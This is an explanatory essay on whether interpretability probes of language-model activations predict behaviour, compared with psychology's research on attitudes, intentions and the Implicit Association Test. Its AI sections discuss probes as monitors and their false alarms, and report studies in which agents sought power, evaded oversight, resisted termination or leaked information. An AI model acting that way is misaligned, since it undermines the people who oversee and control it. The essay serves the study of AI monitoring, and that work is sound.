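# Do Internal Concept Activations Predict What a Model Will Do?

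## Concepts, probes and dispositions

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, which differ in regular ways from one kind of text to another. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of these networks, use the differences to tell whether a concept such as harm, deception, desperation or wealth plays a part in what the model is processing. Some hope the same readings could warn of bad behaviour before it shows in the output.

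Whether concept activations can predict a model's behavior depends on how closely a concept's presence inside the network is associated with what the network does next. Psychologists have studied a similar problem for much longer. For instance, people's attitudes predict their behavior best when the two match in action, target, context and time (the "compatibility principle").

### Activations, directions and probes

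Nearly all current language models pass text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every token, each layer adds its output to a running total, a list of several thousand numbers. An *activation* is this list at one layer while the network processes a piece of text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, read the activation at the last token of a text, where the network has already processed everything before it.

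Suppose a researcher wants to find the concept of power. They collect 500 short texts about gaining control over people or resources and 500 texts on other matters, run all of them through the model and save one activation for each. The simplest *concept direction* is the difference between the two averages:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the mean activation for the power texts and μ₀ is the mean for the others. To score a new text with activation h, the researcher projects h onto the direction v by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which is written v·h. *Projection* is the standard way to read such a direction, and *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) applies it to correct and incorrect computer code. The direction depends heavily on the choice of texts. If all the power texts are about politics and all the others are about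 cooking, the direction will separate politics from cooking.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that learns from labelled activations. The usual linear version is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is close to 1 for the power texts and close to 0 for the rest. When w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5, and when it is 2, p is 0.88. A text yields an activation at every token, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers several ways to combine them, including the mean, the maximum, the last token alone and weighted averages.

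The weights w also form a direction, though usually a different one from v. In a simple example, activations have only two numbers, and both average 2 higher for power texts. Within each class, the two numbers vary independently, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 1. The difference of means is (2, 2). Dividing each difference by that number's variance gives the direction that best separates the classes, (0.5, 2), which relies mostly on the second number because it varies less. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter, from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means a pattern, along which activations move when the concept changes.

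In real models, the directions that different methods find can be nearly unrelated. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried three methods of telling from activations which side prevails when a model's instructions conflict. Their best balanced accuracies were 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92. Yet the difference-of-means and logistic directions had an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.07, where 1 means the same line and 0 a right angle. It is therefore a little misleading to speak of *the* power direction in a model, as if there were only one.

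### Steering and ablation

Reading leaves the model alone. Two further techniques change its activations while it runs, to see what happens to the output.

*Steering* adds a concept direction during generation. In the version that Sadeghi and Becker use, the activation h becomes

h + a‖h‖w

where w has length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and a sets the strength of the push. If the model grabs more permissions as a grows, the direction can influence that behaviour. A strong enough push in almost any direction changes something, however, so the researchers compared directions at an equal side effect, which they measured as the shift in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models they studied, the direction that read the concept best was not the one that steered it best. Steering worked better nearer the difference of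 means.

*Ablation* goes the other way and removes a direction or component. For a direction w of length 1, the new activation is

h − (w·h)w

which has no component left along w. If the behaviour stops, it depended on that component. If it continues, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information along another direction or rebuild it in a later layer.

### Three questions about a probe for power

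With these tools, a researcher can ask whether the concept of power can be read from a model's activations, whether that reading predicts power-seeking, and whether the activations being read cause it. Each question needs a different experiment, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

To test readability, the researcher runs the probe on labelled texts that were not in its training data. A probe can still score well by memorising which words go with which label. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, guard against this with a control task, an idea from earlier work. They train a second probe on labels assigned to words at random and subtract its score from the real probe's score.

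To test prediction, the researcher uses the model's behaviour instead of labelled texts. They record the probe's reading before the model acts, then compare it with what the model does. The probe's *predictive validity* is how well the two agree. Testing causation requires steering or ablation, followed by the same observation of behaviour.

A reading can predict an action without causing it. A power probe might respond to the vocabulary of system administration, and tasks with that vocabulary might offer more chances to take unneeded permissions. Such a probe could be a useful alarm for those tasks but fail if the model were deployed in a bank, where the vocabulary is different. Conversely, a direction may change behaviour when a researcher pushes hard along it, but vary too little in ordinary use to predict anything. Some readable information also appears to have little effect on the output.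 *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6% of answers flipped after the removal of features that a truth probe weighted heavily but to which the model's answer was less sensitive.

Another difficulty is that a model can represent the concept of power for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. A good probe for that concept could score high when a user asks for a summary of Napoleon's career, when a minister in a story plots against the king, or when the model is working as an agent on a company's servers and is about to grant itself administrator rights. All three scores would be correct, because the labels in the probe's training data marked only whether a text concerned power. But for someone who wants to predict the model's next action, the first two are false alarms.

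In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied directions for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that token. The directions did not by themselves keep a lasting record of any one character's state, including that of the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversation. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn of a related weakness in deception probes, which can be triggered by high-stakes vocabulary, role-play or a villainous persona when nobody is deceiving anyone.

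One remedy is to change the labels. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) distinguishes *detection features*, internal information that a behaviour is present in text already written, from *prediction features*, internal information about a behaviour that has not yet occurred. To find prediction features, a researcher should label each activation with what the model went on to do, because labels that describe only the text so far tend to produce a detector.

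### Dispositions as rates of behaviour

To say that a model "will seek power" is to attribute a disposition to it. Philosophers use the term for properties that show only under certain conditions. A glass sitting safely on a shelf is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) adds that dispositions come in degrees; a thin glass, for example, is more fragile than a sturdy vase. Researchers who evaluate AI systems often say "propensity" instead. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, as distinct from capabilities, which are what a system is able to do.

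For a language model, the natural measure of a *disposition* is a rate of behaviour over repeated trials under stated conditions. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Kortukov and colleagues sample ten responses to each prompt and compute

rate = (number of responses that show the behaviour) / 10

Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced some responses that showed the behaviour and some that did not. For those prompts, a single response does not reliably show what the model tends to do.

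How often a model seeks power depends on the conditions in which it is tested. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) placed seven models in the role of administrator of a Linux computer and counted as power-seeking any attempt to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. Across 2,800 tasks, human reviewers confirmed 40 cases, or 1.4%. The corrected rate for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.56%. Power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. A probe that predicts the rate on short tasks may therefore do worse on long ones.

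The behavioural labels are also disputable. Azarm and colleagues used another language model as a first judge, and the reviewers rejected 11 of its 51 flags. Some of the remaining cases may have been confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, tended to start the next task in the queue without being asked, and the researchers suggest that hallucination inflated its score.

### Correlation and noisy measurements

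When both the reading and the behaviour are quantities, their relationship is usually summarised by the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so an r of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation. For example, if probe scores and rates of power-seeking correlate at 0.30 and both follow bell curves, a prompt with an above-average probe score has about a 60% chance of an above-average rate of power-seeking, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The probe score is then informative, but it is a weak basis for a decision about any single case.

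Noise makes correlations look smaller than they are. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects true differences rather than random error. Random errors add to the spread of each measure but, provided they are independent, do nothing to make the two move together, so the correlation shrinks:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

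If the true correlation is 0.30, and the probe score and behavioural measure have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, measurement error reduces the observed correlation to 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.16. r² drops from 9% to less than 3%. With these reliabilities, even a perfect underlying correlation would appear as only 0.55.

The obvious way to reduce noise in the behavioural measure is to sample several responses per prompt. Suppose that a model's true rates of power-seeking average 0.3 across a set of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.2. One response per prompt then gives a measure with reliability of about 0.19. Ten responses raise it to 0.70 and a hundred to 0.96. A probe that tracked the true rates perfectly would correlate at just 0.44 with single responses, so a low correlation in a study that sampled once per prompt is weak evidence against the probe. A study can also correct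 the observed correlation for noise to estimate what perfectly reliable measures would show. This is legitimate when the question is how two underlying properties relate, but it does not help someone who has to act on the readings of a noisy probe.

### Thresholds and rare behaviour

Many outcomes are yes or no, such as whether the model leaked the password. For these, researchers usually report the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A value of 1.0 means that the activations separate the two conditions completely (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026).

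The AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases. Using the probe as an alarm also requires a threshold, the score above which it flags a case. A lower threshold catches more of the bad cases (a higher true-positive rate) but also flags more harmless ones (a higher false-positive rate). The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common the behaviour is.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 episodes involve power-seeking, and that a probe catches 90% of them at a 2% false-positive rate. It flags 90 power-seeking episodes and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 23 is correct. Yet the probe is excellent by ordinary standards. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width in the two groups, its AUROC would be about 0.99.

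| Test set | Bad episodes | Harmless episodes | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 100 | 100 | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| Rare behaviour | 100 | 99,900 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

The balanced row is closer to what most published tests report. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks set the share of bad cases far higher than is likely in deployment. In the rare case, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be right.

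*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to catch the tool calls in which an agent leaks information. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused. Only 24% of its flags were real leaks, although leaks in this test were far more common than one in a thousand. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each flag only prompts a quick check by another model, but halting the agent at every flag would make the agent close to useless.

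### What a probe adds to the text

A probe may predict behaviour well and still be redundant. If the user has written "take over the server by any means", the text alone is reason to expect trouble. Researchers therefore compare the probe with a *text baseline*, a predictor that uses only the text. The probe's *incremental validity* is how much it improves prediction over evidence that is easier to obtain. Suppose a text classifier predicts power-seeking with an AUROC of 0.78 and a power probe reaches 0.80. The fair test is to combine them. If the combination reaches 0.81, the probe has added 0.03. If it reaches 0.90, the probe and the classifier were using different information despite their similar scores.

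How much probes appear to add can depend on the baseline. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes with a logistic regression on word frequencies in the prompt. The probes did only modestly better before the model had reasoned about its decision, but much better afterwards. However, the baseline used only the prompt, and a human or automated monitor could often read the reasoning as well, so the later gap probably overstates the benefit of access to activations.

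The model's own output probabilities are another easily obtained source of evidence. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, half of them wrongly. A probe on its activations distinguished the correct answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.964, but the margin by which the model favoured its answer scored within 0.076 of that. For two other models the gap was 0.010 or less. Comparisons between probes and monitors that read only text have been similarly mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites several tasks on which probes matched or beat such monitors, and an auditing study in which access to the model's internals brought no measurable gain.

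## How well people's stated attitudes predict their actions

An *attitude* is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as an ethnic group, a law or a new product. Psychologists usually measure attitudes by asking people questions and turning their answers into a score. They care about these scores largely because they expect them to predict what people will do, though for several decades the evidence suggested that the scores barely predicted behaviour.

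### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

Starting in 1930, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States for two years with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was strong and the law restricted their immigration, so LaPiere expected many places to turn the couple away. They visited 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one of the 251 places, an auto-camp, refused them. LaPiere thought the service was better than ordinary in 72 of the restaurants.

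Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask whether the establishment would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 places that replied, 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. LaPiere also received 128 replies from places the group had never visited, of which 113 said no, 14 were unsure and one said yes. The two sets of replies were similar, so the visits probably had little effect on the answers. These counts come from *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of University of Frankfurt lecture slides that also covers the main criticisms of the study.

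One criticism is that the person who dealt with the couple was often not the person who answered the letter. A waiter or desk clerk met the couple, while an owner or manager probably wrote the reply. The letter also asked about a whole ethnic group, whereas the staff met two charming, well-dressed people who spoke unaccented English and usually had LaPiere, a white American, with them, though staff also served the couple 31 times when he was absent. It is also more awkward to refuse guests in person than by letter.

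LaPiere found that the letters were far more hostile than the service, but his data also can't be used to tell whether the most hostile owners ran the least welcoming hotels. That would require a correlation, which needs variation in both measures, and here there was almost none, since only one place refused the couple and only one reply was a yes.

LaPiere was mainly attacking questionnaires. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later readers misunderstood this. LaPiere treated an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so the gap was between people's real attitudes and what a questionnaire records. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, similarly argues that we infer attitudes from behaviour, and that filling in a questionnaire is itself behaviour. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether attitudes predict behaviour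 in general, but one can still ask whether people's questionnaire answers predict what they do elsewhere. Most later research has studied that second question.

### Wicker's review

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies that had measured both attitudes and actions. The average correlation was about 0.15, meaning that attitudes accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in behaviour. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to be unrelated or weakly related to actions than closely related to them.

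Kruglanski and colleagues describe a study by Linn, of the kind Wicker relied on. Linn asked white women whether they would, hypothetically, pose with a Black man for a photograph that would circulate widely. Later the women received what looked like a real request to do so, as part of a racial integration programme, and 59% of them responded differently from how they had said they would. The mismatch was greatest among women who had expressed more positive attitudes, perhaps because they had initially agreed to more and so had more to back out of.

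Measurement error shrinks correlations, so noisy questionnaires could explain some of the weak results, but probably not all of them. Armitage and Christian cite a 1937 study in which Corey used an established, reliable attitude scale and found a correlation of just 0.02 between attitudes and behaviour.

### The compatibility principle

A better explanation was that researchers had been using general attitudes to predict specific actions. For example, they might measure a person's attitude to religion and use it to predict whether that person went to church. But someone can think well of religion and still stay home on Sunday because they are ill, have small children or find the preacher dull.

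The compatibility principle, that attitude and behaviour should match in action, target, context and time, goes back to *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977). In the studies they reviewed, attitudes were strongly related to behaviour only when the two corresponded closely in at least target and action. To predict whether people will exercise at the gym next week, then, a researcher should ask how they feel about doing that, rather than about health or sport.

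LaPiere's letter does badly by this standard. It named roughly the right action, accepting someone as a guest. But the target was an entire ethnic group instead of this couple, the context was an exchange of letters instead of a meeting at the front desk, and the letter specified no time.

The best-known demonstration of the principle concerns contraception. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, followed 244 married women from a midwestern American city for two years. The women reported several attitudes, from very general to very specific, and the researchers compared each with the women's use of the contraceptive pill over the following two years. *Attitudes and Behaviour* gives the four correlations:

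| Attitude measured | Correlation with pill use | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Towards birth control | 0.08 | under 1% |
| Towards oral contraceptives | 0.32 | 10% |
| Towards using oral contraceptives | 0.53 | 28% |
| Towards using oral contraceptives during the next two years | 0.57 | 32% |

The first question is nearly useless because a woman may strongly approve of birth control and still not take the pill. Her husband may use condoms, the pill may make her ill, or she may want a baby. Naming the pill specifies the target, and asking about *using* it specifies the action. These two changes produced almost all of the improvement, as Ajzen and Fishbein's review would suggest. Adding the time period raised the correlation by only 0.04.

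The same women also reported their attitudes towards having a child, though whether a couple trying for a baby conceives is partly outside their control. Davidson and Jaccard found that events outside a person's control considerably weakened the link between attitudes and behaviour. The link was also weaker over two years than over one, and weaker when the women's attitudes changed during the first year. The women's level of education made no difference.

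This precision has drawbacks. A question about using the pill in the next two years is close to asking a woman what she plans to do, and many of the women who answered favourably may already have been taking it. The correlation of 0.57 does not show how much the attitude question adds to asking, "Are you on the pill now?" Each question also covers only one behaviour, so a researcher who wanted to predict condom use or sterilisation would need a new question for each.

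Compatible measures of attitude and behavior can still fail to match. Linn's hypothetical question described nearly the same act as the later request, with the same kind of partner and the same publicity, but most of the women still acted inconsistently with their answers. It is easier to imagine doing something that would bring embarrassment or other unpleasant consequences than to agree to do it.

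### Predicting many acts at once

Researchers who want to keep a general measure of attitude can pair it with an equally general measure of behaviour, which is called *aggregation*. They might count how many of a hundred religious acts, such as praying, fasting and giving money, a person performs in a year, rather than check whether the person attends church this Sunday. Each act has causes besides religious feeling, so a shift worker may miss services but pray every day. When researchers add up many acts, these other causes tend to cancel out, while the influence of the general attitude accumulates.

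Suppose that an attitude correlates at r with each act, and that any two acts correlate at c with each other. If all the acts vary equally, the attitude's correlation with the total of n acts is

R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

If an attitude's correlation with a single act (r) is 0.15, the average in Wicker's review, and the correlation between acts (c) is 0.10, then the attitude's correlation with a combined score is 0.34 for ten acts and 0.45 for a hundred. It cannot exceed 0.47, however many acts are included. An attitude that barely predicts one act can therefore be a moderately good predictor of many acts combined.

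Observing a wide range of acts averages out lasting obstacles as well as chance. Watching only someone's church attendance for fifty Sundays would remove much of the week-to-week chance, but it would still count a shift worker's timetable as a lack of religious behaviour.

Aggregation cannot make the attitude a better guide to one particular act, so its correlation with church attendance this Sunday is still 0.15. A general attitude is much more useful for predicting how religious a person's life will be overall than for predicting whether they will attend a particular service.

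### The average strength of the link

*Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled the results of 88 studies of attitudes and later behaviour in a meta-analysis. The average correlation was 0.38, well above Wicker's figure, but attitudes still accounted for only 14% of the variation in behaviour.

Correlations varied widely around the average. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them, when they were stable over time and when they came to mind easily. They also predicted it better when people's feelings about the thing agreed with their beliefs about it, or when people had direct experience of it. Kraus measured the size of these effects with q, the difference between two correlations after a standard transformation, and found an average of 0.39. Around a mean correlation of 0.38, that is about the difference between a correlation of 0.20 for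 weak attitudes and 0.53 for strong ones. Correlations were also higher when the attitude and behaviour measures were equally specific, as the compatibility principle predicts.

*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005), a much larger meta-analysis covering 797 studies, found a similar average. The correlation was 0.41 when social pressure and the difficulty of the act were average, and weaker when either was higher. This helps explain why the hotel clerks didn't act on the prejudice in the letters, since they would have had to insult two polite strangers in person.

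Both of these reviews included attitudes toward things people already knew. Someone who has bought the same coffee for years will probably like it, find it easy to say so and buy it again next week, so it is hard to tell how much the attitude contributes to the purchase. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, avoided this problem by pooling only studies of new attitudes. Participants learned about something unfamiliar, such as a puzzle, a product or a proposed university policy, then reported their attitude and later had a chance to act on it. Glasman and Albarracín included only studies that observed what people did, and left out those that measured only intentions.

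The 41 studies contained 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 participants. The average correlation between attitudes and behavior was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.54. Correlations in single conditions ranged from −0.24 to 0.81, partly because many of the groups were small.

In some of these experiments, attitudes predicted behaviour much better when people had something at stake. Sivacek and Crano asked students for their views on a proposal for comprehensive exams at their university. Attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.64 among the 27 students who felt the exams would affect them most, compared with 0.17 among those with moderate stakes and 0.24 among those with low stakes. In an experiment by Leippe and Elkin, the link almost disappeared when students expected to discuss their views. Among students with a stake in a university policy, the correlation was 0.74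 if they did not expect a discussion and 0.08 if they did. Each group had only 28 students, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. People who expect an audience may adjust what they say to suit it, and then act differently in private.

In several experiments, researchers also asked people to analyse the reasons for their attitude before reporting it. Wilson and Dunn found that this made the reported attitudes less predictive of behaviour. The correlation was 0.25 among people who had analysed their reasons and 0.54 among those who had not. A later study by Wilson and colleagues found no such difference, with a correlation of 0.60 in both groups.

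Glasman and Albarracín conclude that attitudes guide behaviour best when they are easy to recall and stable. Direct experience and repeated reporting make an attitude easier to recall. Confidence, information relevant to the behaviour and hearing only one side of an issue make it more stable. The evidence for direct experience is mixed. In an experiment by Regan and Fazio, the correlation between attitudes and behaviour was 0.42 for people with direct experience of the issue and 0.04 for people without it. But in simple comparisons across all the reviewed studies, direct experience went with weaker correlations, probably because many of the studies offering it used puzzles, which few people care much about. When Glasman and Albarracín traced the separate paths of influence, they found that direct experience strengthened the link by making attitudes easier to recall.

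Their average of 0.52 is probably higher than it would be in everyday life. Nearly all the studies took place in laboratories with college students. The researchers measured behaviour immediately after the attitude in 44% of the conditions, and never much more than two weeks later in the rest. The women in Davidson and Jaccard's study had two years in which their attitudes could change.

### Changing intentions to change behaviour

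A correlation does not show that changing people's attitudes would change their behaviour. To test this, researchers have mostly run experiments on *intentions*, people's plans to act. In Ajzen and Fishbein's theory of reasoned action, an intention is the last step before behaviour and depends on the person's attitude to the act and what other people would think of it. McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour.

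Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, reviewed 47 randomized experiments in which the treatment strengthened people's intentions. On average, the treatment group exceeded the control group by 0.66 standard deviations in intention (d = 0.66) and 0.36 in behaviour (d = 0.36). The average treated person therefore had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%.

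The drop is no bigger than the correlation would predict, although psychologists often cite it as evidence of a gap between intention and behaviour. If the whole correlation of 0.53 were causal and the relationship linear, raising intentions by 0.66 should raise behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35, which is almost exactly what Webb and Sheeran found.

The agreement may be partly luck. The two figures come from different sets of studies, and a treatment that strengthens intentions can also affect behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people a skill. McDermott contrasts the result with a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau. As *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out, how well something predicts behaviour does not generally show how much behaviour will change when someone manipulates it. Still, the experiments are good evidence that intentions have some causal effect, and that a campaign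 that changes intentions will probably change behaviour less.

### Self-reported behaviour

The pooled results show a moderate link on average, which is hard to reconcile with Wicker's pessimism. Researchers can expect a stronger link when they ask a specific question about a specific act, and the people answering have a firm view and are free to act on it. *Attitudes and behavior*, an earlier literature review, concluded that most studies found a relationship large enough to matter, but too small for attitude questions to replace measures of behaviour.

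There is still reason to doubt the exact size of the link, because many studies measure behaviour by asking people what they did. Kraus found higher correlations when people reported their own behaviour. Someone who has just praised exercise may exaggerate how often they went running, out of vanity or a wish to seem consistent, and this would make attitudes and behaviour seem more closely linked than they are. The contraception study may have the same weakness, since it was a survey and the women presumably reported their own pill use.

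Self-report cannot account for the whole relationship, since Glasman and Albarracín found an average correlation of 0.52 with observed behaviour alone. But they studied new attitudes over short periods, so their result is weaker evidence about the attitudes that interested LaPiere, which people have held for years and may not want to admit. To measure those attitudes, many psychologists stopped relying on direct questions and turned to indirect measures such as reaction times.

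## The Implicit Association Test and discrimination

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologists Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998, is the best-known of these indirect measures. It measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures into categories. If someone groups young faces with good words faster than with bad ones, psychologists infer that the person associates youth with goodness. They call the result an *implicit* measure and a questionnaire answer an *explicit* one. Many hoped that the test would reveal prejudices people conceal or do not notice in themselves, and so predict discrimination better than a questionnaire.

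### From reaction times to a score

In the version about race, Black and White faces and pleasant and unpleasant words appear on a screen one at a time, and the person sorts each with a left or right key. The standard test has seven blocks:

| Block | Left key | Right key | Typical number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White faces | Black faces | 20 |
| 2 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words | 20 |
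| 3 | White faces and pleasant words | Black faces and unpleasant words | 20 |
| 4 | Same as block 3 | Same as block 3 | 40 |
| 5 | Black faces | White faces | 40 |
| 6 | Black faces and pleasant words | White faces and unpleasant words | 20 |
| 7 | Same as block 6 | Same as block 6 | 40 |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 teach the person which key to use. White faces share a key with pleasant words in blocks 3 and 4, and Black faces do in blocks 6 and 7. The score compares these two pairs of blocks. People tend to find whichever pairing comes first easier, so half of them usually start with Black faces and pleasant words sharing a key.

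The usual score, D, is the difference in average response time divided by how much the person's response times vary. The scorer first discards responses slower than ten seconds, and excludes anyone who answered in under 0.3 seconds on more than a tenth of the trials, since they were probably pressing keys without looking. In the common version, a person who makes an error has to press the correct key while the clock keeps running, so errors count as slow responses. The calculation is then

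D = ½ × [(M₆ − M₃) / S₃,₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / S₄,₇]

where M is the mean response time in a block and S is the standard deviation of all the responses in two blocks taken together.

Suppose a person averages 780 milliseconds in block 3 and 900 in block 6, then 700 in block 4 and 820 in block 7. The standard deviation is 300 for the first pair of blocks and 250 for the second. D is the average of 120/300 and 120/250, or 0.44. By convention, a score between 0.35 and 0.65 is called a "moderate" preference for White people. That label is based on a statistical rule of thumb, not on evidence about how people with such scores behave.

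The IAT's D score depends on more than associations. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) lists several other influences, including guessing and how easily a person switches between tasks or suppresses an impulse.

The scores are also fairly unstable. When people take the test twice, the two scores typically correlate at about 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scores above average the first time has about a two in three chance of doing so again, compared with one in two if the scores were pure noise. Responses within a single sitting are more consistent than that, so some of what the test measures probably depends on the day or the situation rather than the person.

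### Three reviews and three averages

Three large meta-analyses have tested how well IAT scores predict behaviour. The first, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), by Greenwald and three colleagues, covered topics ranging from consumer choices to drug use. On average, behaviour correlated at 0.274 with IAT scores and 0.361 with self-report. For behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT was the better predictor, at 0.236 compared with 0.117 for self-report. Supporters of the test had hoped for this result, since people have most reason to hide their attitudes when the topic is race.

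*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) reviewed only studies of race and ethnicity and reached a much less favourable conclusion: the IAT's average correlation was 0.14, about the same as self-report's 0.12. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues) later covered about six times as many participants as either earlier review had for behaviour between groups, and found an average correlation of 0.10.

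| Review | Which correlations it included | Size | Average for IAT | Average for self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* | Many kinds of behaviour, where theory or the original researchers predicted a link | 122 reports, 14,900 people | 0.274 (0.236 for Black–White behaviour) | 0.361 (0.117) |
| Oswald and colleagues | Race and ethnicity, with any outcome that arguably measured discrimination | 46 reports, 86 samples | 0.14 (0.148 for Black–White behaviour) | 0.12 (0.10) |
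| Kurdi and colleagues | Any behaviour towards a social group, including cases with no reason to expect a link | 217 reports, 36,071 people | 0.10 | 0.15 for attitudes, 0.08 for stereotypes |

Most of the difference between the first two reviews comes from their inclusion rules. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek showed this in 2015 in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* by comparing the two sets of data. The 100 correlations that appeared identically in both averaged 0.259. Another 52, which Oswald and colleagues included but the 2009 review's rule would have excluded, averaged 0.025.

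One study, for example, used two IATs, one measuring liking for Black or White people and one measuring how strongly they were associated with athletics or academic work. The researchers expected only the second to predict how people judged a Black student's academic ability. The 2009 review included only the second test's correlation with those judgements, while Oswald and colleagues included both tests' correlations. They also included 33 correlations with behaviour towards White people, which averaged −0.02.

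A smaller part of the gap came from splitting samples. If liberals in a study score lower on the test and also discriminate less than conservatives, analyzing the two groups separately removes the part of the correlation that comes from the difference between them. For one set of studies, the 2009 review had 14 correlations averaging 0.143, while Oswald and colleagues, who split the samples more finely and obtained additional data, had 38 averaging 0.070. When Greenwald and colleagues applied the 2009 rules to the Black–White data from the later review, the average rose to 0.204, close to the original 0.236.

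There is a good case for leaving out behaviour towards White people alone, because discrimination is a difference in treatment, and someone who is rude to everybody does not discriminate. Oswald and colleagues' own results support this, since the test correlated at 0.22 with differences in how people treated Black and White targets. But the original researchers' predictions may be unreliable, because researchers can decide which results they expected after seeing them. So 0.236 is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of what a new study would find, and 0.148 is probably too low for a well-chosen outcome.

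Neither rule explains why Oswald and colleagues found an average correlation of just 0.07 between IAT scores and small, spontaneous acts, such as posture and facial expression during a conversation. Many psychologists had expected implicit bias to show most in these acts, because people control them less than their words. The highest average correlation, 0.42, was with brain activity, which is not behaviour, and it was based on only eight samples.

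### Stronger and weaker studies

The correlations in Kurdi and colleagues' review averaged 0.10 but varied widely. Their 90% prediction interval, the range where they expect most correlations to fall, ran from −0.14 to 0.32. They argue that any single figure is therefore misleading and that it is more useful to ask which studies find a link.

They pointed mostly to differences in method. Correlations were higher in studies that set out to test the link between IAT scores and behaviour, used the standard IAT or a close variant, and chose attributes that were true opposites, such as fat and thin. They were also higher when studies compared the treatment of two groups instead of measuring the treatment of one, and when the behaviour closely matched the association. The 13 studies that met all these conditions had an average correlation of 0.37, about the same as the average for stated attitudes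 in Kraus's meta-analysis. Six studies that did badly on these conditions averaged 0.02.

The figure of 0.37 is encouraging but fragile. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.54, and Kurdi and colleagues chose the conditions partly because each was associated with higher correlations in the same data. They also acknowledge that researchers in some of the studies classed as "focused" on the link may have emphasised it only after finding it. When an additional coder who did not know the results judged how well the association and behaviour matched, the match no longer made a significant difference. The compatibility principle works well for stated attitudes but has only uncertain support here.

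Most of the individual studies were also far too small, with a median sample of 40 people. If a study of that size finds a correlation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.40, which includes almost every value that either side in the debate believes. Kurdi and colleagues say that many of the studies should never have taken place.

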